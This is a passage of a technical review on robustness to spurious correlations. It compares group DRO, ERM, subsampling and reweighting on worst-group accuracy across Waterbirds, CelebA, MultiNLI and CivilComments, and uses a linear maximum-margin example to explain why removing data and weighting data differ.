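| Sagawa and colleagues | small search, worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | no group labels | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 settings, worst-class accuracy | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 50 settings, worst-group accuracy | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |

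Access to group labels can't explain the whole range, because Sagawa and colleagues also selected by worst-group validation accuracy in their small search and still reached only 47.8% on CelebA. They tried three strengths of weight decay, each paired with one learning rate. Idrissi and colleagues got their best ERM result on CelebA with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001. In their experiment on strong weight decay, Sagawa and colleagues had used the same weight decay with a learning rate ten times smaller and reached 37.8%. Other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that a search has to vary both settings together.

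With a stronger baseline, group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 27.7 to 1.6 points on Waterbirds and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA between the tuned comparison of 2019 and the later study. Ordinary training with the right settings could therefore achieve much of the earlier gain on these image datasets. On MultiNLI, tuning made almost no difference to ERM, which stayed between 65.7% and 67.6% in all four teams' experiments. Group DRO's lead there was about as large in the later study (10.4 points) as in the earlier one (11.3).

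### How much of the data balancing uses

SUBG keeps only 224 images on Waterbirds, 5,548 on CelebA and 9,126 sentence pairs on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, it discards more than 98% of the landbirds on land, yet it has the highest score in the table. Each of the five runs drew a new subset and the standard deviation was only 1.1 points, so the choice of images seems to matter little.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the tasks are too easy or reweighting fails to make good use of the extra data. They also question the usual advice to collect more data when the aim is worst-group accuracy. However, a network pretrained on ImageNet needs few images to learn which of its features identify a waterbird, so the result doesn't show that 224 images would be enough for a network without pretraining. More data from the smallest group would also let SUBG keep more examples from every other group.

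They suggest that early-stopped resampling works in nearly the same way as subsampling. RWG draws examples with replacement, so in a short run it draws every minority example many times but may never draw some of the majority examples. The expected number of distinct examples is easy to derive. A single draw from a group of $N$ examples misses a given one with probability $1 - 1/N$, and $k$ draws all miss it with probability $(1 - 1/N)^k$. The expected number of distinct examples after $k$ draws is therefore

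$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^k\right) \approx N\left(1 - e^{-k/N}\right).$$

For CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues state that the best RWG model stops after three epochs, when training has covered only 44% of the majority examples. If an epoch has 162,770 draws, one for each training image, then each of the four groups receives about 40,693. The formula then gives a coverage of non-blond women and men of 44% after one epoch and 83% after three. The paper's list of best settings also gives a different stopping point, an average of 6.2 epochs over the five runs, by which time coverage is 97%.

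For all four datasets, the same calculation compares the share of the largest group that SUBG keeps with the share that RWG draws at least once before its best stopping point. The CivilComments figures assume the four-group version of the dataset.

| Dataset | Examples kept by SUBG | Share of training set | Share of largest group kept by SUBG | RWG's best stopping epoch | Share of largest group drawn by RWG |
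|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 224 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 3.0 | 64% |
| CelebA | 5,548 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 6.2 | 97% |
| MultiNLI | 9,126 | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 64% |
| CivilComments | 50,924 | 18.9% | 8.6% | 3.0 | 74% |

Early-stopped resampling therefore omits some majority data, but far less than subsampling does. By its best stopping point on Waterbirds, RWG has drawn each landbird on land about once and each waterbird on land about 64 times. SUBG's best runs there passed over all 224 images in its subsample about 175 times. Despite these differences in training data, the two methods end within 1.5 points of each other on every dataset.

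### The MultiNLI exception

Idrissi and colleagues explain group DRO's lead on MultiNLI in two parts. The spurious correlation is mild because few sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the classifier has to learn other features anyway. Balancing removes the correlation completely but severely limits what the network can learn, because subsampling discards most of the data and early-stopped resampling has a similar effect. Group DRO can penalise the correlation more flexibly.

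The counts support the first part, since only 7% of the training pairs contain one of the four negation words. But Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that simple balancing may work only where the spurious correlation is present in a large majority of the data, and CivilComments doesn't fit that rule. Only 40% of its comments mention an identity, and although these are toxic more often than the others (16% compared with 8%), most comments of both kinds are non-toxic. Balancing still did well there, with 72.0% for RWG and 71.8% for SUBG, compared with 69.9% for group DRO. MultiNLI is, however, the only one of the four datasets whose classes are already the same size. On the others, balancing the groups also corrects a large class imbalance, so there is more room for it to improve results.

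The second part of the explanation, the loss of data, is plausible for SUBG. SUBG does well on CelebA while keeping an even smaller share of the data, but judging whether one sentence contradicts another probably takes more examples than recognising blond hair. If lost data explained SUBG's low score, RWG should score well above it, because by its best stopping point RWG has drawn about 141,000 distinct pairs, which is 68% of the training set and 15 times as many as SUBG keeps. RWG scores only 0.7 points higher. It could have trained for up to seven epochs, which would have covered nearly all the data, but its best validation score came after two. A shortage of distinct examples therefore can't be the main reason for RWG's low score.

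As further support, Idrissi and colleagues show one pair of sentences. In the first, the narrator remembers who brought the coffee, and in the second, the narrator has forgotten. The model trained with group DRO correctly classified the pair as a contradiction, relying on the word "remembering", while the models trained with RWG and SUBG did not. Idrissi and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, and it can't show that the methods differ this way in general.

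Sagawa and colleagues' explanation, that resampling overemphasises the rare group, fits RWG's early stopping better. RWG draws each of the 1,521 entailment pairs with a negation word about 23 times per epoch. The network can fit these pairs quickly, and further repetition then mostly makes it memorise them. Group DRO's adaptive weights can prevent this.

A third explanation is based on what the negation words mean. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features by two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, and its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example would produce the label. For the sentiment of a film review, the director's name is low on both. Negation is rarely sufficient for a contradiction but is often necessary.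 For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum, but "The differential will grow" does not. A good classifier therefore has to use negation together with the rest of the sentence, whereas it can ignore the background of a bird photograph.

Joshi and colleagues argue that balancing can't be expected to equalise accuracy across groups when the feature is necessary, because each group then requires different knowledge. They tested this on MultiNLI data with RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. The irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks added to some sentences, and the necessary one was a large overlap between the words of the two sentences. For each feature, they split the data into two groups, equalised the classes within each group, trained on one group and tested on the other. With the exclamation marks, accuracy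 was similar in both groups. With word overlap, a network trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially on entailment, even though overlap had not been correlated with the label in training.

This would explain why some MultiNLI groups still do worse under equal weights, and why adaptive weights help. But the experiment concerned word overlap, and Joshi and colleagues did not compare balancing with group DRO, so applying the result to negation and adaptive weights is an inference.

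Yang and colleagues also classify Waterbirds and CelebA as containing spurious correlations, but MultiNLI as having only attribute imbalance, which means that one value of an attribute is much rarer than another. Across 20 methods, they found little improvement over ERM on datasets dominated by attribute imbalance when no group labels were available. Without those labels, group DRO can only adapt the class weights, and it scored 64.1% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.4% for ERM. Group DRO's advantage on this dataset thus depends on knowing which pairs contain negation, as well as on adaptive weights.

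Two further results show that group DRO isn't the only way to do better on MultiNLI. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 74.7% by training the network with ERM on all the data and balancing the groups only when refitting the last layer. Complete balancing can evidently go with a high score if it doesn't affect the training of the feature extractor. However, *UNMASK* (2026) reports only 37.9% for last-layer retraining with BERT on a different split of the data, so this evidence is mixed. In the same experiments, ERM reached 62.1% and a product of experts 71.3%. A product of experts trains the classifier together with a second model that captures the bias, which makes the classifier less likely to learn it. The lowest accuracy was on neutral pairs with negation. The test data contained only 87 of these, so a single pair changes the score by more than a point.

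Overall, the evidence suggests that the equal weights matter more than the amount of data. But neither Sagawa and colleagues nor Idrissi and colleagues tested other fixed group weights.

### Training time and regularisation

SUBG's small training sets make each epoch short. The median time per epoch was 5 minutes for SUBG, 33 for RWG, 39 for both ERM and group DRO, and 74 for JTT. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that subsampling is about seven times faster than group DRO.

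But an epoch of SUBG covers far fewer examples, and the methods need different numbers of epochs. A fairer measure of computation is the total number of examples processed before the best stopping point. On CelebA, SUBG needed 8.2 epochs of 5,548 images, or about 45,000 images, while group DRO needed 15.4 epochs of 162,770, or about 2.5 million. Group DRO therefore processed 55 times as many examples as SUBG on CelebA, and it processed 22 times as many on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the smallest of the three datasets, SUBG needed 175 epochs and group DRO only 6, so SUBG processed more images, about 39,000 compared with 29,000.

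SUBG also needs less regularisation. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the model selection using only networks with the weakest weight decay (0.0001) and no early stopping. The average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets changed as follows:

| Method | Full tuning | Weak regularisation only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 64.1% | 9.4 points |
| RWG | 78.4% | 66.4% | 12.0 points |
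| SUBG | 78.8% | 77.3% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | 10.3 points |

Under weak regularisation, SUBG's average is 7.1 points higher than group DRO's, even with MultiNLI included. RWG's advantage over ERM shrinks to 2.3 points. The accuracy curves during training show the same pattern. RWG and group DRO reach their highest worst-group accuracy early and then decline, while SUBG stays steady, most clearly on Waterbirds.

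The experiment removes early stopping and strong weight decay at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. The best individual settings suggest that early stopping matters at least as much as weight decay. On Waterbirds, RWG and group DRO did best with a weight decay of 1.0 and three to six epochs, while SUBG did best with a weight decay of 0.01 and 175 epochs. On CelebA, SUBG instead did best with a stronger weight decay than group DRO, 0.1 compared with 0.0001.

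Idrissi and colleagues recommend that practitioners try subsampling first, because it trains quickly, stays stable in long runs and depends little on regularisation. The advice suits large image datasets when the tuning budget is limited. On a dataset like MultiNLI, practitioners who followed it without also trying group DRO would lose about nine points.

The difference in regularisation also suggests that removing data affects the trained network differently from reweighting it. Idrissi and colleagues found the same difference in a linear toy problem, where group resampling needed careful early stopping to work but group subsampling needed no special care. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2023) traces the benefit of discarding data for linear classifiers to the tails of the data distribution, which have an important effect on worst-group accuracy.

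## A linear example of why removing data and weighting data differ

Group subsampling needs less regularisation than group resampling and group DRO, and for linear classifiers the reason can be explained exactly. With long training, a linear classifier approaches a solution that depends on which examples are in the training set, but not on how heavily each is weighted.

### The maximum-margin limit

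Logistic regression is a common way to train a linear classifier, such as the last layer of a network. For an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$, a classifier with parameters $\theta$ predicts the sign of the score $\theta \cdot x$, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,\theta \cdot x})$. The training data are separable if some $\theta$ classifies every example correctly. In that case the loss has no minimum, because doubling such a $\theta$ lowers the loss of every example. Without regularisation, gradient descent therefore makes the length of $\theta$ grow without bound, and only its direction can converge.

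Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, credit Soudry and colleagues with the theorem that describes this direction. It converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This classifier solves

$$\min_{\theta} \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i.$$

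Each example contributes one constraint, and its weight in the loss does not appear in the problem. Wang and colleagues explain this with whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 50 is the same as including it 50 times, and the 49 extra copies only repeat its constraint. The result holds for all positive weights, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal account of it in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Deleting an example, by contrast, removes a constraint and can change the solution.

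The shape of the loss shows why the weights fade. When an example's margin $m = y\,\theta \cdot x$ is large, its loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}.$$

A weight of 50 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. This shift matters when margins are around 2 but becomes negligible as they grow without limit.

### A worked example

Take 100 majority examples and 2 minority examples, with half of each in either class. Every input has three coordinates that are not zero:

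- a spurious coordinate of size 1, whose sign matches the label in the majority and contradicts it in the minority
- a core coordinate of size 0.5, whose sign always matches the label
- a private noise coordinate of size 2, which is zero for every other example.

The noise coordinates let the classifier memorise training examples, because the parameter on each coordinate changes the score of only one example. A new example has its own noise coordinate, for which the classifier has learned nothing, so only the spurious and core coordinates affect its score.

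Let $a$ be what the spurious coordinate adds to the margin of a majority example, and $b$ what the core coordinate adds to the margin of any example. The two parameters are then $a$ and $2b$, and their squares sum to $a^2 + 4b^2$. A majority example has a margin of $a + b$ before memorisation, so its noise coordinate must supply the missing $1 - a - b$. This takes a parameter of size $(1-a-b)/2$, which adds $(1-a-b)^2/4$ to the squared length of $\theta$. For a minority example, the spurious coordinate counts against the label, and the missing amount is $1 - b + a$. Over all 102 examples, the maximum-margin classifier minimises

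$$a^2 + 4b^2 + 25(1-a-b)^2 + 0.5(1-b+a)^2.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $53a + 49b = 49$ and $49a + 59b = 51$, so $a = 0.54$ and $b = 0.42$. A new majority example has a margin of $a + b = 0.96$. A new minority example has a margin of $b - a = -0.12$, so it is misclassified. The classifier still gets both minority training examples right by memorising them.

The classifier relies more on the spurious coordinate because doing so leaves little to memorise. A classifier that uses the core coordinate but not the spurious one has a squared length of at least 3.46. One that uses the spurious coordinate but not the core one has a minimum of 2.85, even though it needs a large noise parameter for each of the two minority examples. Using both coordinates lowers the minimum to 1.66.

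Now discard 98 majority examples, which leaves two majority and two minority examples. The classifier minimises

$$a^2 + 4b^2 + 0.5(1-a-b)^2 + 0.5(1-b+a)^2.$$

This expression is strictly convex and doesn't change when $a$ is replaced with $-a$, so its only minimum is at $a = 0$. The expression then becomes $4b^2 + (1-b)^2$, which is smallest at $b = 0.2$. New examples from every group now have a margin of 0.2, so the classifier gets them all right.

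| Training data | $a$ | $b$ | Margin of a new majority example | Margin of a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 majority, 2 minority | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.96 | −0.12 |
| the same, with minority losses multiplied by 50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.96 | −0.12 |
| 2 majority, 2 minority | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 majority, 100 different minority | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

A weight of 50 gives the two minority examples the same total weight as the majority, but it does not change the solution. The last row shows the effect of adding 98 new minority examples instead. Each would bring its own noise coordinate, so memorising the minority would become as hard as memorising the majority. Copies of the same two examples share the same two noise coordinates, so they do not make memorising the minority any harder. Subsampling solves the problem by making the majority as easy to memorise as the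 minority. Its drawback is that the core coordinate supplies only a fifth of each training example's margin, and noise supplies the rest.

### Why early stopping rescues the weights

In the same example, suppose training starts with all parameters at zero and minority losses have a weight of 50. In the first gradient step, the majority and minority gradients cancel for the spurious parameter, so it stays at zero. For the core parameter, they point in the same direction. After this one step, well before the limit, the classifier is right on new examples from every group.

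But the noise parameter of each minority example has grown 50 times as much as that of each majority example. The minority losses therefore fall faster, and from the second step on the majority influences the spurious parameter more, which starts to make that parameter grow. If training continues long enough, the model misclassifies new minority examples.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed that the effect of weighting also fades in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, similar to the 78% for networks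 that differed only in their random seed.

The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. BERT normally needs three or four epochs of fine-tuning, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiment on detecting paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT therefore ends while the weights still matter. An L2 penalty, a form of weight decay, also preserved part of the effect, since it stops the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't penalise large parameters, did not preserve it. Some effect also remained after 1,000 epochs in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, but it vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation. They could not explain why. The ResNet-50 used on Waterbirds and CelebA also has batch normalisation,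 so the effect of weighting may last longer there than the linear theory suggests.

When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images in one class, the network assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Their experiments concerned classes, not groups defined by a spurious attribute.

### Larger models and spurious correlations

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) made the link to spurious correlations in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They studied overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. On CelebA, they trained networks of increasing width with a group-weighted loss. The narrowest network had a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data scored below 40%. On Waterbirds,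 they trained logistic regression on random projections of features from a pretrained network. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 projections, but at most 57.6% with enough projections to fit all the training data. Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets.

Group subsampling reversed the trend, so larger models did better on the worst group too. On CelebA, an overparameterised network trained on 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group, about ten points more than the best network trained on all the data with weighting. Their average accuracies were nearly equal, at 88.9% and 88.7%.

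To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, with core and spurious features. Larger models did worse on the worst group, as they had on the real datasets. This effect disappeared when they replaced the spurious signal with noise or made the majority and minority the same size.

Their theoretical model has the same three ingredients as the worked example, except that its core feature is weak because of noise rather than small size. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority, so its squared length grows with the number of minority examples. A classifier that relies on the core feature has to memorise every example in which that feature is misleading, which is a constant fraction of the training set. If the majority is large enough, the classifier that relies on the spurious feature is shorter. They prove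 that the maximum-margin classifier can then be wrong on at least two thirds of the worst group, while a weighted classifier without noise features is wrong on less than a quarter of that group. The proof requires a majority of at least 99.95%, far more than the 95% in Waterbirds, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it is on the benchmarks.

### Group DRO as a form of reweighting

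Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that this limit also applies to group DRO, even though it changes its weights during training. They define generalised reweighting as any method that runs gradient descent on a weighted average of the example losses, whether the weights are constant or change from step to step. The definition covers ERM, loss weighting and group DRO.

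The paper proves that, for a linear classifier with logistic loss, all such methods converge to the maximum-margin direction under three conditions. The inputs must be linearly independent, the learning rate must be small enough, and each example's weight must converge to a positive constant. The first condition holds in the worked example because every input has its own noise coordinate. The third is plausible for group DRO on separable data because its weights change in response to differences between the group losses, which vanish as all the losses approach zero.

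With squared loss, every gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters, however the examples are weighted. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so every method that reaches zero loss from the same starting point must end there. In the worked example, that solution is again $a = 0.54$ and $b = 0.42$, since all 102 constraints hold with equality. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where ERM, loss weighting and group DRO converged to the same parameters.

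An L2 penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. This agrees with the 2019 experiments, in which group DRO needed regularisation.

The paper's title is broader than its theorems, which cover only linear models and extremely wide networks, both trained to convergence. For unregularised logistic loss, they cover only linear models. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can make the methods differ, but cite studies of real applications in which it did not significantly improve on ERM. On the four standard benchmarks, early stopping clearly can bring a significant improvement. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result with the same focus on overparameterised models.

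Wang and colleagues locate the problem in the loss function instead of the size of the model. They replace the exponential tail of the logistic loss with a polynomial one, so that the loss of an example with a large margin $m$ shrinks like $1/m^{\alpha}$. Multiplying such a loss by $w$ is equivalent to dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, and this factor doesn't fade as the margins grow. The limiting direction now minimises

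$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i)^{\alpha}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\theta\rVert = 1 \text{ and every margin being positive.}$$

In the worked example with $\alpha = 1$, a minority weight of 50 is slightly too small, but any weight from about 62 into the hundreds of thousands classifies new examples from both groups correctly. Wang and colleagues' theory is consistent with the finding that balancing weights can be too small. For imbalanced classes with $\alpha = 1$, they prove that test error is low when the weight is close to the cube of the class ratio. In their experiments on CelebA and on imbalanced images of cats and dogs, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points.

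### Tails and overlap

Subsampling doesn't always improve on the maximum-margin classifier. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri et al.) shows that the benefit can depend on the tails of the data distribution. The maximum-margin boundary lies midway between the convex hulls of the two classes (the smallest convex regions that contain each class's training points), so the outermost points determine its position.

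A larger sample of Gaussian data extends further from the mean. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. In one dimension, if one class has 10,000 examples and the other has 100, the boundary lies about 0.7 too close to the smaller class. Subsampling removes this shift, apart from chance variation. With uniform data, both samples extend almost to the end of the range, so the boundary hardly shifts.

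Imbalanced groups can also change the direction of the boundary. Suppose all groups have the same round shape and differ only in their means. If the majority sample extends far enough to surround the minority sample, no minority points lie on the edge of the hull. The maximum-margin classifier is then the same as it would be without the minority, and it uses the spurious feature. If the two samples extend equally far, as large uniform samples do, the classifier does not use the spurious feature, even without subsampling.

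In these theorems, the number of examples grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed. The worked example instead has a new dimension for every example, and subsampling helps there even though the noise has no tails. In each class, the hull contains the average of the 50 majority examples, whose noise has a length of $2/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.28$ instead of 2. The noise in a single minority example can't be averaged out this way. Sample size can therefore distort the boundary even without extreme values.

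To test the theory on real data, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced the last-layer features of a ResNet-50 to their four main directions of variation. Training a linear classifier on a balanced subsample of these features raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The features did not look uniformly distributed. The result is consistent with the theory but doesn't establish that tails cause the gain.

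Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask more broadly whether any algorithm that uses all the data can do better than subsampling. They measure each algorithm's excess error (its error on balanced test data minus the lowest possible error) on the distribution where it does worst. Each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the probabilities involved can change only gradually with the input.

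When the classes are imbalanced, no algorithm can guarantee an excess error below a constant times $1/n_{\min}^{1/3}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. A simple classifier that divides the range into bins and predicts the more common label in each achieves this rate after subsampling. Even unlimited majority data would not improve the rate, because the best prediction at each point depends on which class is more likely there, and uncertainty about the minority class would remain.

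For imbalanced groups, whether subsampling is optimal depends on how much the groups' inputs overlap. The overlap $\tau$ runs from 0, when no input could come from both groups, to 1, when their distributions are identical. With no overlap, majority examples provide little information about the region where the minority lies, and subsampling is again optimal up to a constant. With more overlap, majority examples become useful, and the upper bound on subsampling's error exceeds the theoretical lower bound by a factor proportional to $(\rho\tau + 2)^{1/3}$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of majority to minority examples. For $\rho = 50$, this expression rises from 1.3 at $\tau = 0$ to 3 at $\tau = 0.5$.

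These are worst-case results, so methods that exploit something specific about the data could still do better, and subsampling doesn't necessarily beat weighting on a given dataset. Chatterji and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images. Adding dog images raised the accuracy of weighted networks by about 6 points, while adding cat images raised it little or not at all. The number of minority examples limited these networks even though they trained on all the data.

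### When weighting is as good or better

The difference between weighting and subsampling disappears when data are unlimited. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, prove this for any distribution and any loss. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of group $g$ among $m$ groups. Weighting multiplies the loss of each example by $1/(m\pi_g)$, so the expected loss is

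$$\sum_g \pi_g \cdot \frac{1}{m\pi_g}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g] = \frac{1}{m} \sum_g \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g].$$

The right-hand side is also the expected loss after group subsampling, so both methods have the same best classifier. They differed in the worked example because every training input had its own noise coordinate, which the classifier could use to memorise that input. With unlimited data and a fixed number of features, the classes normally overlap, so no classifier separates them and the weights determine which errors the best classifier makes.

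A last layer retrained on a few thousand examples lies between the two cases. For squared loss and Gaussian features, Welfert and colleagues bound the squared error in the fitted parameters by a multiple of $p/n$ for weighting and $p/n_{\min}$ for subsampling, where $p$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of examples. Weighting should therefore do better on small samples, and in their simulations it did at the smallest sizes. On real features, using logistic regression with a strong penalty, the two methods were about equal. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.0% for weighting and 90.1% for subsampling. On CelebA it was 78.3% for weighting and 80.7% for subsampling, which varied by about 3 points between runs. *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2025) extends the comparison to data with label noise.

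If the sample is limited but not separable, the usual weights are too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive better ones for two Gaussian classes and squared loss. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the minority and majority class, and let $\delta = d/n$ be the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. The weight on the minority class that equalises the two error rates is

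$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second corrects for the limited sample. With a minority share of 20% and one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected weight is 7. As the sample grows, $\delta$ approaches zero and the correction disappears. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$, the minority class has the higher error rate at every finite weight.

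Subsampling also balances the classes, but it shrinks the sample, which raises $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.5 in the same example. If each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, Stromberg and colleagues' formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% for the corrected weight and 9.1% for subsampling. Weighting therefore does better here, although subsampling did better on separable data.

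Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-34 to recognise straight hair, which appears in 21% of CelebA images. Most of the network's features were redundant, so they set $d$ to three, the number of directions that captured 99% of the variation. With 20 retraining images, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight clearly improved accuracy on the worse class. With 1,000 images, the two weights are almost identical, and neither was the best, perhaps because the validation and test data differed slightly. Stromberg and colleagues expect the theory, which concerns imbalanced classes, to extend to groups, but they did not test it on a spurious correlation.

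## Balancing classes without group labels

Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing classes by resampling (RWY) raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over their four benchmarks, from 73.5% with ERM to 76.2%, while balancing them by subsampling (SUBY) lowered it to 69.6%.

Class resampling gained 6.2 points over ERM on CivilComments, 3.2 on CelebA, 0.6 on Waterbirds and 0.4 on MultiNLI. Class subsampling fell 10.1 points below ERM on CivilComments, 3.1 on Waterbirds and 2.7 on MultiNLI, and matched it on CelebA. Among the methods that train without group labels, Idrissi and colleagues found only one significant difference, which was the low score of class subsampling on CivilComments.

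The MultiNLI result indicates how noisy these comparisons are. Class subsampling discards only 309 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, so it is nearly the same as ERM, yet the two ended 2.7 points apart. Variation between runs would not normally produce a gap that large, so the random search over settings probably accounts for much of it.

When Idrissi and colleagues selected models without group labels, class resampling still did best, but it fell sharply to 63.1%. ERM fell to 57.9% and class subsampling to 45.2%.

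### How class balancing changes the groups

Class balancing gives each of the $K$ classes the same share of the training data and leaves the proportions within each class alone. A group of $n_g$ examples in a class of $n_y$ examples therefore ends up with the share

$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{n_g}{n_y}.$$

Groups in a rare class gain and groups in a common class lose. Resampling, loss weighting and subsampling all produce the same shares, but only subsampling reduces the number of different examples:

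| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Left after class subsampling | Share before | Share after class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| | landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 22.0% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 12,550 | 44.0% | 25.9% |
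| | non-blond man | 66,874 | 11,717 | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| | blond woman | 22,880 | 22,880 | 14.1% | 47.1% |
| | blond man | 1,387 | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 18,958 | 55.1% | 31.1% |
| | non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 11,557 | 33.6% | 18.9% |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 12,731 | 4.7% | 20.9% |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 17,784 | 6.6% | 29.1% |

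Class balancing nearly balances the groups on CivilComments, where the smallest group share rises fourfold, from 4.7% to 18.9%. That share roughly triples on CelebA, doubles on Waterbirds, and hardly changes on MultiNLI. The gains from class resampling follow the same order, but only the gain on CivilComments is large compared with the variation between runs.

Class balancing cannot weaken the association between the label and the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, the odds of a water background are 1,057 to 56 among waterbirds and 184 to 3,498 among landbirds, a ratio of 359. This ratio depends only on proportions within each class, so class balancing doesn't change it. The ratio is 15 on CelebA and 2.3 on CivilComments. Group balancing would reduce it to 1 on all three datasets.

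Class balancing can make the spurious attribute more useful for prediction. In the original CelebA data, predicting "blond" for women and "not blond" for men is correct 55% of the time, while always predicting "not blond" is correct 85% of the time. After class balancing, the gender rule is correct 71% of the time and a constant prediction only 50%. Training therefore no longer favors predicting "not blond" for nearly everyone, which helps with both blond men and blond women, but it now favors using gender.

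### Where class subsampling hurts and helps

LaBonte and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that class subsampling harms a small group if that group belongs to the larger class. On Waterbirds, it keeps 1,113 of the 3,682 landbirds, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On CelebA, the larger class consists of two groups of similar size, and the only small group is in the smaller class. Class subsampling therefore keeps all 1,387 blond men, who make up that small group, and discards only non-blond people.

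In their experiments, class subsampling was the worst of the balancing methods on Waterbirds and the best on CelebA, where it reached 74.1% worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues' tuned results agree on Waterbirds.

LaBonte and colleagues attribute the harm from class subsetting to the smaller proportion of landbirds on water. But class resampling reduces that proportion to the same 2.5%, and it reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. The two methods differ in how many distinct images of landbirds on water they keep, which is 184 for resampling and 56 for subsetting.

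The number of images doesn't fully explain the result either, because group subsampling also leaves 56 landbirds on water, yet it scored 89.1%. Group subsampling removes exactly as many minority images as class subsampling does, which contradicts Hill and colleagues' suggestion that it does well on Waterbirds because it avoids removing them. The difference is that group subsampling discards another 2,002 images from the two majority groups. Class subsampling on Waterbirds therefore loses minority data without breaking the correlation.

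### The collapse in long training

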